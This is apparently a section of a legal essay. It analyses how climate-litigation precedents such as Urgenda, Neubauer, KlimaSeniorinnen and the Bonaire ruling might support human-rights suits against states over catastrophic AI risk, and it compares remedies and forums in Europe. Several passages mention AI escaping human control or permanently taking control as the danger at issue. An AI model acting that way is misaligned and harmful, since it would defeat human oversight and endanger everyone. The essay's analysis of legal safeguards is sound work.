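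A duty to assess the danger and publish the result is easier to enforce, because a judge can see whether the document exists. In 2024, in a case about indigenous Sami children, the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child asked Finland to assess the effects on children's rights before granting mining permits. But courts lack the expertise to judge whether an assessment is any good. The Lahore High Court faced a similar problem in *Leghari* (2015) and set up a commission to monitor whether Pakistan's government was carrying out its own climate policy. A court in an AI case could likewise appoint specialists and give them access to unreleased models. But according to Lozada Gomez and Çalı, Asghar Leghari, who brought the Pakistani case, has since complained that academics' accounts of it leave out how little the government did. An assessment might still identify the neglected precaution that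 a later claimant needs to point to.

The next option is an order to legislate by a certain date, as in *Neubauer*. In August 2024, South Korea's Constitutional Court similarly found that the country's climate law had no targets for 2031 to 2049 and gave the National Assembly until February 28, 2026, to amend it. International IDEA's *Do-Hyun Kim et al v South Korea (Constitutional Court, 2024)* explains that the assembly missed the deadline, partly because of political turmoil, and that the amended law appeared on September 8. The amended law requires emissions to fall by 53 to 61 percent by 2035 and by 84 to 90 percent by 2045. A judge can check compliance with this kind of order by reading the statute.

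In both countries parliament had already passed a climate law with a gap after 2030, and the judges told it to fill the gap. Someone suing over AI in Europe would find it harder to point to a comparable gap, because the main AI statute is EU law, which no national parliament can amend. Parliaments can also undo such changes. Germany has since reversed parts of the amendments it made after *Neubauer*, and International IDEA's *Neubauer et al. v Germany (Federal Constitutional Court, 2021)* describes a new suit by Greenpeace, Germanwatch and 55,000 citizens.

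A court could go further and require the state to license large training runs. In climate cases, judges have reviewed permissions that governments had already granted. In *Finch* (2024), for example, the UK Supreme Court found that permission for oil wells in Surrey was unlawful because the county council had not assessed the emissions from burning the oil. A judge in an AI case would have no existing licence to review and would have to order the state to create a licensing system. Formal compliance would be easy to check, by asking whether a regulator exists and whether developers hold licences. This order would probably reduce the danger more than any other that lets frontier development continue, because developers would need the regulator's approval before training a model, though it would add very little if the regulator approved everything.

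The strongest order to ask for is a halt to AI training. No court in a climate case has told a country to stop burning fossil fuels. One of the nearest examples is a 2018 ruling by Colombia's Supreme Court, which ordered the government to draw up plans against deforestation in the Amazon. Lozada Gomez and Çalı write that the government held the required consultations with indigenous communities and then failed to take meaningful measures. But anyone could see from satellite images that the trees were still disappearing. A halt to AI training would be harder to monitor, since a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a new model or running an old one. A judge would need inspectors, chip records or employees willing to testify to know whether a company had complied.

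In many courts, claimants can ask for a halt, for licensing if the judge refuses a halt, and for a published assessment if the judge refuses both. This seems sensible for an AI case, provided the request for a halt does not make the whole claim look unserious.

### Who should decide how much is enough

Governments object to all but the mildest of these orders, arguing that under the separation of powers elected politicians make policy and judges only apply the law. Judges disagree about where that line is. In 2021 a Brussels court found that Belgium's climate policy breached human rights but refused to set an emissions target because it considered that a task for politicians. Two years later the appeal court in the same case ordered the federal government and two regions to cut emissions by at least 55 percent by 2030.

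*'Urgenda-Style' Strategic Climate Change Litigation in Italy* (Fermeglia and Luporini, 2023) analyses a more ambitious suit. More than 200 claimants asked a civil court in Rome to order a 92 percent cut in emissions from 1990 levels by 2030, whereas the government's plan would have achieved 36 percent. They took their figure from a report on Italy's fair share of the global effort by Climate Analytics, a research group. The court dismissed the case in 2024 because it thought the decision belonged to parliament and the government.

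The Dutch government made the same objection in *Urgenda*, arguing that the order amounted to a command to legislate, which Dutch courts may not give. The Supreme Court read that rule narrowly. It held that a judge may not tell parliament to pass a statute with a particular content, but may order the state to achieve a result, even if this will clearly require legislation. The court therefore set the minimum of 25 percent and left the means to the state. According to International IDEA's *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands (Supreme Court, 2019)*, the government raised that year's green energy subsidies from €2 billion to €4 billion, began taxing imported waste, and closed the Amsterdam coal plant.

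This reply depends heavily on the 25 percent figure. The Supreme Court said that a country's share of the effort is in principle a political decision, and that judges may step in only in clear cases, when a policy falls below what is "clearly the lower limit". The Netherlands had fallen below a range that its own government had endorsed, and an AI claimant has no such range to cite.

The reply is still partly right. The Dutch judges also said that a state may not do nothing, and a court can apply that rule without an agreed figure. The judges expected the state to explain why its policy was good enough, and it lost partly because it could not. A judge in an AI case could therefore order a government that had done nothing to take measures and justify them. That order would be useful, but a government that already had a safety institute and a few reporting rules could probably satisfy the court.

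Licensing is a borderline case. An order to pass a licensing statute would dictate the content of legislation, which the Dutch rule forbids. A judge might instead order the state to make sure nobody starts a training run above a certain size without independent review, and let the government decide how. But the judge would still have to choose the size. A halt fits the Dutch reasoning worst, because it leaves the state almost no choice of means.

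The German judges could also answer the objection by saying that the constitution itself requires climate action, because Article 20a commits the state to protecting the natural foundations of life. Someone suing over AI would have to rely on general rights to life and freedom, which are much less specific about what parliament must do.

Judges also have a practical reason to be careful. *Let the Courts Decide?* (Bookman, Doyle and colleagues, 2025) concludes that climate litigation can strengthen democracy, but warns that relying too much on judges risks a political backlash and that people may lose faith in democracy if governments ignore the rulings. An order to halt a large industry because of a disputed danger would run both risks. On the other hand, young people and those not yet born would live with the consequences of a catastrophe longest, and many of them have no vote.

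### Whether one country's order would help

According to the University of Victoria's *Urgenda Foundation v. State of the Netherlands*, the Dutch government also argued that cutting emissions at home would achieve nothing, because other countries' emissions would cancel out the cuts and industry would move abroad. The Supreme Court answered that no reduction is negligible, because every tonne the Netherlands does not emit leaves more of the carbon budget. If each country could excuse itself by pointing to its small share, few would have to act. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court agreed, and its press release *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021) adds that Germany must not give other states an incentive to undermine co-operation.

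The Dutch argument works because emissions add up. AI risk may not add up, because one developer might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing one over some period. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6 percent. If a court stops one developer and the others carry on as before, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98^4, or 7.8 percent. On these assumptions, stopping one developer would be worth doing, much like cutting one country's emissions.

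But the other four might hire the idle engineers, buy the unused chips and take over the customers. If this raised each one's chance from 2 to 2.5 percent, the total would be 1 − 0.975^4, which is 9.6 percent again. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a small shift of work to the other developers could cancel the benefit. If the developer that had to stop was also the most careful one, the order could make things worse. The developers' risks also may not be independent. If nobody knows how to control a sufficiently capable model, whoever builds one first causes the disaster, and stopping one company changes only who causes it and when.

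A claimant would not have to prove that the order she seeks would prevent a catastrophe. Stoyanova (2024) explains that positive obligations rest on the idea that people would have been better protected if the state had acted. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the European Court of Human Rights considered it enough that the measures the state had failed to take had a real prospect of changing the outcome or reducing the harm. A halt that merely moved the work to another country would fail that test. Judges dismissed the argument that activity would move elsewhere in *Urgenda*, but it counted against the order in the Shell case, so a claimant cannot assume that they would dismiss it.

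A national order could still help. Developers often say they cannot slow down because their rivals would overtake them, so a halt in the leading country would remove some of that pressure from everyone else. Companies behind the leader also learn from its products and published research, and they would lose some of that help. The case for an order is much stronger in the United States, where most frontier developers are based, than in a country with one laboratory. It is weaker if the followers are only a few months behind and see the halt as their chance to win.

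Some countries also control equipment that every developer depends on. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the extreme ultraviolet machines used to make the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government decides whether it may export them. A Dutch court order about those export licences could therefore affect developers everywhere. It would work slowly, because chips already in data centres would keep running. China is also trying hard to build its own machines, which could weaken the order's effect.

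Dutch judges have intervened in exports before, though cautiously. In February 2024 an appeal court ordered the government to stop exporting F-35 fighter jet parts to Israel because of the risk of serious violations of the laws of war. In October 2025 the Supreme Court held that the appeal judges should not have assessed that risk themselves, and gave the government six weeks to reassess the export licence. An AI claimant might win a similar order to reconsider, but in the fighter jet case treaties and EU rules set out when a government must refuse an export. No comparable rule requires the Dutch government to refuse the export of a chip-making machine because of the danger of AI.

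A government can also influence developers through market access, by refusing to let a company sell models that have not passed certain tests, wherever the company trained them. Few developers would want to give up the whole EU market, but a company could withhold its best model from Europe.

A court order might also encourage a treaty. Claimants in many countries copied *Urgenda*, and a state that has restricted its own developers can more credibly ask others to do the same. But the Dutch government argued that an order would weaken its position in international negotiations. This worry seems more serious for AI than for climate, because a government that a court has already forced to halt development can no longer offer a halt in exchange for one by its rivals. A judge could reduce the problem by ordering a halt that lapses if other countries don't join by a set deadline, although that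 starts to look like conducting foreign policy.

### The rights on the other side

An order to stop AI development or require a license for it would restrict other people's rights. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects scientific research and the freedom to run a business. Germany's constitution protects research especially strongly, allowing limits only for the sake of another constitutional interest, such as human life. American developers would also claim a right to free speech, as xAI has done in challenging a Colorado law on AI discrimination.

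European courts usually resolve such conflicts with a proportionality test. They ask whether a measure pursues a legitimate aim, whether it helps to achieve that aim, whether something less restrictive would work as well, and whether the benefit justifies the burden. Preventing mass death is a legitimate aim. Whether a halt would help depends on the displacement problem, so a developer could argue that closing its laboratory would mean losing jobs and knowledge without making anyone safer.

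A halt would be hardest to defend on the question of whether less restrictive measures would be enough. The developer would propose better monitoring, outside testing or limits on what a model may do unsupervised, and the claimant would have to show that these could not control the danger. She might succeed if independent experts testified that nobody yet knows how to control the planned model. An order that stopped only training runs above a certain size, and only until someone had tested the safeguards, would be much easier to defend than a ban on all frontier work.

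The final weighing is difficult because a long halt might cause deaths by delaying medicines that AI would have helped to discover. Roughly 60 million people die every year. If a one-year halt delayed treatments that would have prevented 1 percent of those deaths, about 600,000 more people would die. By the same crude arithmetic, a halt that reduced the chance of human extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point would save 800,000 lives on average. Neither the 1 percent nor the hundredth of a point is based on evidence, and a judge would be right to distrust a case that depended on them.

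The law gives the patients limited help. In *Hristozov v. Bulgaria* (2012), people with terminal cancer wanted an experimental drug that no country had authorised. The European Court of Human Rights found that Bulgaria had not violated their right to life by refusing it. If dying patients have no right to an existing unapproved drug, other patients can hardly claim a right to one that AI has not yet discovered. An order could also exempt specialised medical systems, such as those that predict protein shapes. Developers would reply that general-purpose models now do much of the useful research, and a judge would need to hear evidence on that.

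In 2010 Germany's Constitutional Court upheld strict liability rules and a public register for genetically modified crops, although scientists had not settled the crops' long-term effects. It rejected objections based on freedom of research and business. The ruling would help a government defend an AI law it had chosen to pass. It would help a claimant much less, because the court allowed parliament to be cautious but did not require it to be.

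The judges in *Neubauer* said that climate action has no absolute priority over other constitutional interests but gains weight as warming gets worse. A claimant challenging AI development could likewise argue that the case for restrictions grows stronger with each more capable model. But AI risk has no measure that a judge could look up, as there is for warming.

### Years of litigation, months between models

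*Urgenda* took just over six years, from November 2013 to December 2019. The South Korean case took more than four years from the first complaint in 2020, and the National Assembly took two more to change the law. *Neubauer* was unusually quick, partly because the claimants could go straight to the Constitutional Court. Natural Justice's *Neubauer et al. v. Germany* (2022) dates the filing to February 2020, and the court decided the case in March 2021. But the court decided it together with other complaints, one of which dated from 2018.

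An AI case that took as long as *Urgenda* and ended in December 2026 would have begun in November 2020, when OpenAI's best-known model was GPT-3 and ChatGPT was two years away. By the time it ended, the evidence in the original complaint would be almost worthless. The gaps between new models are far shorter than any of these lawsuits. Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, Claude 3.5 in June, Claude 3.7 the following February and Claude 4 in May 2025. An order that named a particular model would be out of date before the first appeal, so a claimant should define the order by size, capability or type of use, and ask the court to review the definition regularly.

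A court order can take effect long before a case ends. The Dutch district court made its order in June 2015, about nineteen months after Urgenda sued, and the order applied throughout the appeals. But the government did too little for years and had only twelve months to meet the target after the final ruling, which encouraged hurried measures. Emissions later rose again, and the Netherlands no longer met the 25 percent target in the years after 2020. If an AI developer merely postponed a training run until a court deadline had passed, the order would only delay the danger.

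A claimant who cannot wait can ask for interim relief, a temporary order that applies until the court decides the case. The European Court of Human Rights grants it when there is an imminent risk of irreparable harm, mostly to stop a state from deporting someone who may face torture or death. The harm from an AI catastrophe would be irreparable, but the claimant would struggle to show that it was imminent.

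When deciding whether to grant an interim order, Germany's Constitutional Court compares the consequences of refusing it if the complaint later succeeds with the consequences of granting it if the complaint later fails. This should favour a complainant who fears extinction, because extinction is irreversible and a developer can recover from a few months' delay. But the court sets a high bar for interim orders, and it refuses them if the complaint is inadmissible or clearly unfounded. The woman who feared the Large Hadron Collider would have been refused an order for that reason, however terrible the disaster she described.

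Before ordering a defendant to stop while a case is pending, American federal courts ask whether the claimant will probably win, whether she will probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, which side would suffer more from a mistake, and what the public interest requires. In *Winter* (2008), environmental groups wanted to restrict the US Navy's use of sonar in training because it could injure whales. The Supreme Court lifted the restrictions they had won and said that a mere possibility of irreparable harm is not enough. A private claimant also normally has to put up security to cover the defendant's financial losses if the order turns out to be wrong. If the order halted a frontier developer's work, that security could be enormous unless the judge agreed to a token amount.

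So far, a developer has had more success in getting temporary relief than those trying to restrain one. Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act* (2026) reports that xAI filed its challenge to the Colorado law on April 9, 2026. Eighteen days later, on April 27, a federal magistrate judge barred the state from enforcing the law until the court had ruled on xAI's request for an injunction, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation and Other AI Developments*. Florida's motion against OpenAI was still pending after about seven weeks. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the Colorado law had not yet taken effect and the judge only had to keep things as they were. Florida wants a judge to change what a company is already doing, which courts are more reluctant to order before a trial.

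A claimant would do best to ask for interim relief shortly before a particular event, such as a training run that a developer has announced or a plan to let a model work unsupervised on its successor. She could then name a date and ask for a delay of weeks rather than an open-ended halt. Developers do not always announce such plans, so she might first ask the court to make the company preserve its logs and give notice before starting any run above a stated size. A notice requirement would burden the developer very little, and without one she might learn about the training run only after it had finished.

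## Bringing the claim in European courts

Before a claimant in Europe can ask for any of these orders, she has to find a court that will hear her case. This section compares four routes: the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, and the national courts of the Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom.

| Court | Who may sue | Main rights | What the court can order | Main obstacle for AI |
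|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strasbourg | People personally affected; associations, so far mainly over climate | Life; private and family life | A finding of violation, occasionally with general instructions | The opening for associations may not cover AI |
| Netherlands | Foundations and associations acting for others | The same rights, through tort law | A target, a plan or a fresh decision | No agreed limit on AI risk |
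| Germany | Individuals | Life and freedom under the constitution | A deadline for parliament to replace a law | No constitutional clause or statute like those on climate |
| United Kingdom | Victims in the Strasbourg sense | The same rights, through the Human Rights Act | Cancelling a government decision; declaring a statute incompatible | Nobody can use the Act to make ministers propose a law |

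The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg is the best starting point for analysis, because British law has adopted its rule on who may sue and Dutch judges rely on its case law. Claimants normally go there last, since they must first try the remedies available in their own country.

### Individuals and associations in Strasbourg

The European Convention on Human Rights lets people complain about violations of their own rights, but it does not allow an *actio popularis*, a complaint on behalf of the public at large. Climate change strains this rule because almost anyone can claim to be affected. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights worried that accepting too many people as victims would let anyone use the courts to change general policy, while accepting too few might keep even an obvious government failure from ever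 reaching a judge.

The judges set two conditions for individual applicants. An applicant must face a high intensity of exposure to the effects of climate change, and she must have a pressing need for individual protection because reasonable measures to reduce the harm are missing or inadequate. The judges called this threshold "especially high", and the four Swiss women did not meet it.

No individual seems to have met the threshold for victim status since. Columbia Law School's *The ECtHR’s Climate Jurisprudence in 2025* (2026) counts five climate rulings in 2025, none of which accepted an individual as a victim. In *Greenpeace Nordic*, young Norwegians said they suffered from climate anxiety, but the judges held the lack of individual medical certificates against them, the ECHR Blog (2025) notes. The next case is *Müllner v. Austria*, brought by a man with an illness that heat makes worse.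 It was still pending in June 2026, according to Verfassungsblog's *Key Implications of the Next ECHR Climate Case, Müllner v. Austria* (2026).

Even a victory for Müllner would do little to help someone who fears an AI catastrophe. His illness puts him in more danger than his neighbours, whereas human extinction threatens everyone about equally. Someone a chatbot had already harmed could qualify more easily, but her complaint would be about that harm rather than the risk of catastrophe.

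Associations face a much easier test in climate cases. An association must be lawfully established, pursue the defence of human rights as one of its statutory aims, and be genuinely qualified to represent the people affected. It does not have to show that any of those people would qualify as a victim, which is why the Swiss association won even though its four members lost.

Associations still need to document that they qualify to sue. In *Fliegenschnee*, decided in November 2025, three individuals and an association wanted Austria to ban the sale of fossil fuels or take equally effective measures (Strasbourg Observers, 2026). The court rejected the individuals. It also rejected the association, apparently because it had supplied too little information about its members and statutes. Verfassungsblog's *High Thresholds and Wide Margins* (2026) concludes that the court neither tightened nor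 relaxed its rules. An organisation that wants to sue over AI should therefore write human rights into its statutes and recruit members well before it files a claim.

### Whether the opening for associations covers AI

The judges in *KlimaSeniorinnen* justified the easier test by explaining how climate change differs from the harms in their earlier environmental cases. Those cases had involved a particular source, such as a factory, and identifiable neighbours. Greenhouse gases come from countless sources, including heating and farming, and harm people through a long chain of effects. Stopping these emissions means transforming whole economies. The judges added that the damage may be irreversible, and that future generations will bear much of it but have no say today.

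AI has only some of these features. An AI catastrophe could be irreversible, everyone is exposed to the risk, and people not yet born cannot vote on it. But frontier models come from a handful of companies that a government can regulate directly. This helps a claimant argue that the state had a duty to act, but weakens her case for special treatment on standing. The judges also drew on the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives environmental groups access to the courts, and AI safety groups have no equivalent treaty.

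In *Cannavacciuolo*, the Italian waste case, the court declined to extend the easier test to five local associations that had complained alongside the residents. According to Sefkow-Werner (2025), in *Individual vs. representative applications or environment vs. climate issues*, the judges rejected the associations' complaints because their members could complain themselves and the case was "plainly not concerned with the issue of climate change". The ECHR Blog's *A Landmark Judgment* (2025) interprets the ruling as limiting the easier test to climate cases.

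The residents, by contrast, qualified to bring a complaint fairly easily. They only had to live, or have had a relative who lived, in one of the 90 municipalities that the Italian government had listed as affected. No government could draw up such a list for a danger that threatens the whole world. An AI claim could therefore fail under both rules, because the danger is too general for an individual complaint and lacks the connection to climate that would let an association complain instead.

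Two judges objected to the distinction. Judge Serghides would have admitted the Italian associations because the pollution was also widespread, long-lasting and likely to burden later generations. Judge Krenc thought the distinction between climate and pollution cases was artificial, but agreed with the result because the residents had been able to bring their own cases.

Krenc's reason gives an AI association its best argument. Turning away the Italian associations did not keep the issue out of court, but turning away an AI association might leave nobody able to complain. That is one of the two mistakes the judges in *KlimaSeniorinnen* wanted to avoid. The court has also never listed the "special considerations" that can justify letting an association act for others. Even so, the association would probably lose, because it would be asking the judges to widen an exception they have just described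 as narrow.

*Bradshaw v. United Kingdom* (2025) suggests another way to bring a claim. Three people who were members of the British parliament when they complained argued that Britain had failed to protect its elections from Russian interference. The government called this an *actio popularis*. Strasbourg Observers (2026) reports that the judges linked that question to how intense the interference was and how well Britain had responded. They went on to decide the complaint, so the court can sometimes hear individuals' complaints about a diffuse threat that new technology makes worse.

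But the three lost, for reasons that would also hinder someone suing over AI. A state violates the right to free elections only through a "flagrant failure" to protect it. In *Bradshaw and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights also found no clear consensus among states on what to do about such threats, which gave Britain a wide margin of appreciation. European states agree even less about how to prevent an AI catastrophe. The judges were satisfied with Britain's response, which was slow at first but later included inquiries and new legislation.

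If an association's case were admitted and succeeded, the court would normally find a violation and award the association some of its costs. When the court finds a systemic failure, it can also use its pilot-judgment procedure to tell the state what general measures to take. *Cannavacciuolo* was the first environmental case in which it used this procedure. It gave Italy two years to adopt a strategy against the pollution, set up independent monitoring and create a public information platform. In an AI case, it might tell a state to establish an independent body that monitors developers.

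### The Netherlands and the Bonaire ruling

Article 3:305a of the Dutch Civil Code lets a foundation or association sue to protect the similar interests of other people, if its statutes include that purpose and it represents those people adequately. Foundations that have an idealistic purpose and seek no damages can face lighter requirements. The European Court of Human Rights' victim test applies to complaints before that court, so it does not block these suits in Dutch courts. In the climate case *Urgenda*, the Dutch Supreme Court let a foundation rely on residents' rights to life and to private and family life, and Article 3:305a does not limit such claims to climate.

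In the most recent major example, Greenpeace Netherlands and eight residents of Bonaire, a Caribbean island that is part of the Netherlands, sued the Dutch state over its climate policy. In September 2024 the district court in The Hague allowed Greenpeace to bring the claim but not the islanders, because Greenpeace's claim already covered their interests, according to Climate Case Chart's *Greenpeace Netherlands and 8 citizens of Bonaire v. the Netherlands*. The European Court of Human Rights treated the Swiss association and its members in roughly the same way.

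On January 28, 2026, the Hague District Court found that the Dutch State had violated Bonaire residents' right to private and family life and had discriminated against them. Verfassungsblog's *The Bonaire Climate Case* (2026) explains that the State discriminated by failing to take sufficient and timely measures to prepare the island for climate change. The State had also done too little to cut emissions, and Jones Day's *Hague District Court Rules the State of the Netherlands Must Adopt Absolute* (2026) reports that the lack of absolute reduction targets was part of the breach.

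The judges ordered the State to put such targets for the whole economy into national legislation, with interim targets up to 2050, and to draw up and carry out an adaptation plan covering Bonaire by 2030. They did not prescribe figures (Clifford Chance, *Dutch lower court finds Netherlands climate policy breaches the human rights*, 2026). The State therefore has more freedom than under *Urgenda* to decide how much to cut emissions, but less to decide how, because the order requires legislation.

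This combination would help a claimant in an AI case, because it shows that a Dutch court may find a breach without setting the numerical target itself. However, the ruling comes from a court of first instance, and the judges measured Dutch policy against obligations under the UN climate treaties. A court that ordered the State to set a target for AI risk would have no such obligations to refer to.

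### A Dutch foundation sues over AI

Suppose a Dutch foundation whose statutes commit it to protecting residents from dangerous technology sues the State for failing to use its powers over frontier AI. The Netherlands has no leading AI developer, so the foundation focuses on the State's power to license exports of ASML's most advanced chip-making machines, which matters most outside the country. Its claim has to satisfy all five elements.

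Finding a right to rely on is the easy part of the foundation's case. Dutch judges may not review whether statutes comply with the Dutch constitution, but they must apply binding treaties, so the foundation relies on the European Convention on Human Rights. The people it represents live in the Netherlands, so the case avoids the dispute about duties to people in other countries.

The State is also a suitable defendant. It has refused to allow exports of the most advanced machines to China, and in 2023 it introduced a national licence requirement for some older types. EU law allows a member state to add such controls for reasons of public security or human rights. The foundation can therefore challenge the government's own decisions, which are a firmer basis for a claim than its inaction.

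The State would answer that the causal link between the machines and any catastrophe is remote. For example, ASML sells a machine to a chipmaker in Taiwan. The chipmaker makes processors for an American designer, which sells them to a data centre, where a developer might use them to train a model. Most chips from the same machine may end up in phones or other ordinary products. The objection is serious, but a refusal would at least slow the supply of chips, and the foundation only has to show a real prospect of reducing the danger.

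The broad Dutch reading of "immediate" would help the foundation establish the danger, and the foundation could also cite the Bletchley Declaration, which the Netherlands signed. The parties would closely contest whether the evidence shows a real risk, but a Dutch court might accept that it is enough to require the State to investigate.

The broad version of the claim would probably fail because it lacks a measurable limit. Nobody has worked out how many machines the Netherlands can safely export, and no treaty sets a ceiling. The foundation would do better to ask whether the government considers catastrophic AI risk at all when it grants an export licence. The government has explained its export controls mainly by citing military uses of chips and other security concerns. If its files contained no assessment of the danger that AI could escape human control, the judges could identify that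 omission without setting a limit on exports.

The order should match that omission. The foundation could ask the court to make the government reconsider its licensing policy by a fixed date, take catastrophic AI risk into account and publish its reasons as far as security allows. The Supreme Court's ruling on fighter jet parts supports such an order but suggests judges should leave the assessment to ministers. An order to stop all exports would intrude much further into foreign policy and damage ASML and every industry that needs new chips.

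The foundation would have a good chance of a hearing and some chance of winning an order for the government to reconsider. The government might still continue exporting after studying the matter properly.

### Losing freedom later in Germany

Individuals can bring a case to Germany's Constitutional Court if they claim that the state has violated their own constitutional rights. In *Neubauer*, the court accepted that climate policy can affect a person individually even though it affects nearly everyone. Someone who fears AI would therefore find it easier to establish standing there than in Strasbourg, but would struggle to make the argument about freedom that won *Neubauer*.

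The judges read Article 20a of the constitution as a duty to reach climate neutrality, and the Climate Change Act let people use up most of Germany's remaining emissions by 2030. Together, these would legally bind the state to impose drastic restrictions later, so the judges required parliament to spread the burden fairly over time.

A similar claim about AI could argue that if Germany lets hospitals, power grids and ministries become dependent on AI systems that nobody can reliably control, parliament will have only bad options once the danger becomes obvious. It could switch the systems off, badly disrupting life for everyone who relies on them, or leave them running despite the danger. Acting earlier would keep better options open. This argument resembles *Neubauer* fairly closely, since delay makes the later restrictions harsher.

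But both legal links are missing for AI. No article of the constitution commits Germany to keeping AI under control. Article 20a, which protects the natural foundations of life, fits badly because an AI that killed every human being might leave those foundations intact. No German statute caps the total AI risk permitted, as the Climate Change Act did with emissions. Without these, a court could predict that parliament might one day impose emergency restrictions, but not that the law would require it to.

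The court has insisted on such links since 2021. In January 2022 it refused to hear complaints against the climate policies of ten German states, because no law set a fixed emissions budget for each state. Later that year it turned away two people who wanted a motorway speed limit, because they had not shown that the lack of one would lead to drastic restrictions on their freedom. For the same reason, the court would almost certainly find a missing rule on AI too remote from a future loss of freedom.

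In *Neubauer*, the German state itself was going to restrict people's freedom. If an AI system permanently took control, the threat would come from the system, so the claimant would have to argue that the state had failed to protect her. The court rejected that argument in *Neubauer* because the state breaches its duty to protect people only if it has done nothing or its measures are plainly inadequate.

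A less obvious alternative is a complaint to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. Since its 1993 ruling on the Maastricht Treaty, the court has let any voter complain that parliament is transferring so much power to the EU that voting loses its meaning. Permanent loss of human control to AI would deprive voters of more than any EU treaty has. But the doctrine concerns powers that parliament deliberately gives away, and a German court would have to extend it considerably to cover control that a private company loses by accident.

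### What the Human Rights Act allows in Britain

In Europe, the claim would matter most in Britain, because Google DeepMind develops frontier models in London. The Human Rights Act 1998 makes it unlawful for a public authority to violate Convention rights. A judge can cancel an unlawful government decision and must interpret legislation to fit those rights as far as possible.

Under the UK's Human Rights Act, a public authority can act unlawfully by failing to do something, but the Act excludes a failure to propose legislation to Parliament. A claimant therefore cannot use it to sue ministers for not introducing a bill on frontier AI. The claimant would have to challenge ministers' failure to use an existing power, or a decision such as approval for a government-backed data centre.

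Only victims, as the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg defines them, can sue under the UK Human Rights Act, so an association that could bring a claim in Strasbourg might still be unable to bring one in the UK. *Human Rights Climate Cases*, by the law firm Hausfeld, suggests that UK judges might interpret the victim rule more generously to allow claims by associations. That seems possible in climate cases, but much less likely in AI cases unless the Strasbourg court allows associations to bring them first.

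If a statute violates the Convention, a senior court can issue a declaration of incompatibility. The statute stays in force, and Parliament may amend it or ignore the declaration. In 2007 a Scottish court declared the ban on voting by convicted prisoners incompatible with the Convention, but the Westminster Parliament has never repealed the ban.

British judges also tend to give ministers wide discretion. In his lecture *Are rights sufficiently human in the age of the machine?* (2024), Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, describes one of his own cases. Friends of the Earth had challenged the government's decision to invest $1.15 billion in a gas project in Mozambique. The Court of Appeal held that the government needed only a tenable view that the project was consistent with the Paris Agreement. The agreement created no duties in domestic law because Parliament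 had not incorporated it.

Vos also doubts that the Convention's guarantees of a fair trial and private life cover the spread of AI decision-making. In his May 2025 *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls* (Vos, 2025), he suggested considering whether to amend the Convention for the machine age. He is mostly concerned with which decisions people should keep for themselves. A claimant who feared mass death would rely on the right to life, which covers that danger, but would have difficulty proving that the danger is real.

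The weakness of the British remedy could help a claimant who objects to missing legislation. The Strasbourg court requires people to try only effective national remedies first, and it has not treated a declaration of incompatibility as one they must seek. The claimant might therefore reach Strasbourg sooner than she would from a country with stronger courts, though she would still need standing there.

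### The EU courts and the AI Act

Much of Europe's law on frontier AI comes from the EU, but suing the EU directly rarely works. Since a 1963 case about a German importer of clementines, a private person who challenges EU legislation has normally had to show that it affects her because of something that distinguishes her from everyone else. This rule makes it harder for any one person to sue over a danger the more people it threatens. In *Carvalho* (2021), the EU's top court applied the rule to families who wanted stronger climate targets and dismissed their case.

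Environmental groups have a separate procedure for asking the EU's institutions to review administrative decisions. On September 2, 2026, the EU's General Court held that two organisations could not use it to indirectly challenge the climate ambition set by the EU legislature. *Who Can Demand Justification for the EU's Climate Ambition?* (Eckes and Mähönen, 2026) describes that result as expected. AI groups could not normally use the procedure, because it covers only environmental law. Their more realistic option is to sue in a national court and ask the judge to refer a question about EU law to the EU's Court of Justice.

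The AI Act would help both sides in a national court. The claimant could cite the Act's duties on systemic risk and the European Commission's power to demand that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a dangerous model. Because the Act already provides for such measures, a government could not call them unthinkable.

The government would reply that the EU has already legislated, and that the Commission, not the member states, enforces the rules for these models. The Strasbourg court cannot hear a complaint against the Commission, because the EU has not joined the European Convention. The court also presumes that a state respects human rights when it does no more than EU law requires. The claimant's best answer is to focus on powers that remain national, such as export licences, or on gaps in the AI Act. For example, the Act's duties mainly concern models that companies place on the EU market,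 so a model that a Californian developer used only internally could largely escape them.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, which set up the Strasbourg court, has written the first binding international treaty on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in September 2024. Article 4 requires states to keep activities throughout an AI system's life consistent with their existing human rights obligations. The treaty creates no new right to sue, and Vos calls its contents aspirational.

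Article 16 is more useful. It requires each state to assess the need for a moratorium, a ban or another measure on certain uses of AI, but only where the state itself considers those uses incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The article also refers to uses of AI rather than the building of more capable models. The treaty largely excludes research and development unless testing could itself interfere with human rights, and it does not require states to apply it to national security activities.

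By June 15, 2026, the treaty had 21 signatories, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The EU had ratified it a month earlier. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so its ratification does not count toward those three. In late June, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* showed no date of entry into force for the EU.

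Claimants could cite the treaty even before it is in force, as evidence of the kind of common ground between states that guided the Dutch judges in *Urgenda*. Once in force, it will also bind the Netherlands and Germany through the EU's ratification. British courts would give it less weight, for the same reason that they refused to enforce the Paris Agreement.

The Dutch foundation could use Article 16 to support its demand for an assessment. It could ask for the document in which the government considered a moratorium or a ban. If there were none, the foundation could easily prove the omission. If there were a short memo rejecting both, the government would claim to have done what the treaty requires, and the foundation would have to persuade a judge that the memo was not enough.

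## Bringing the claim in the United States

All five companies in the San Francisco suit are American, so an American court could reach more frontier development than any court in Europe. But a European claimant relies on positive obligations, which require the state to act to protect rights, and the federal constitution imposes almost none. Some state constitutions impose more, mainly on the environment.

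### No general duty to protect

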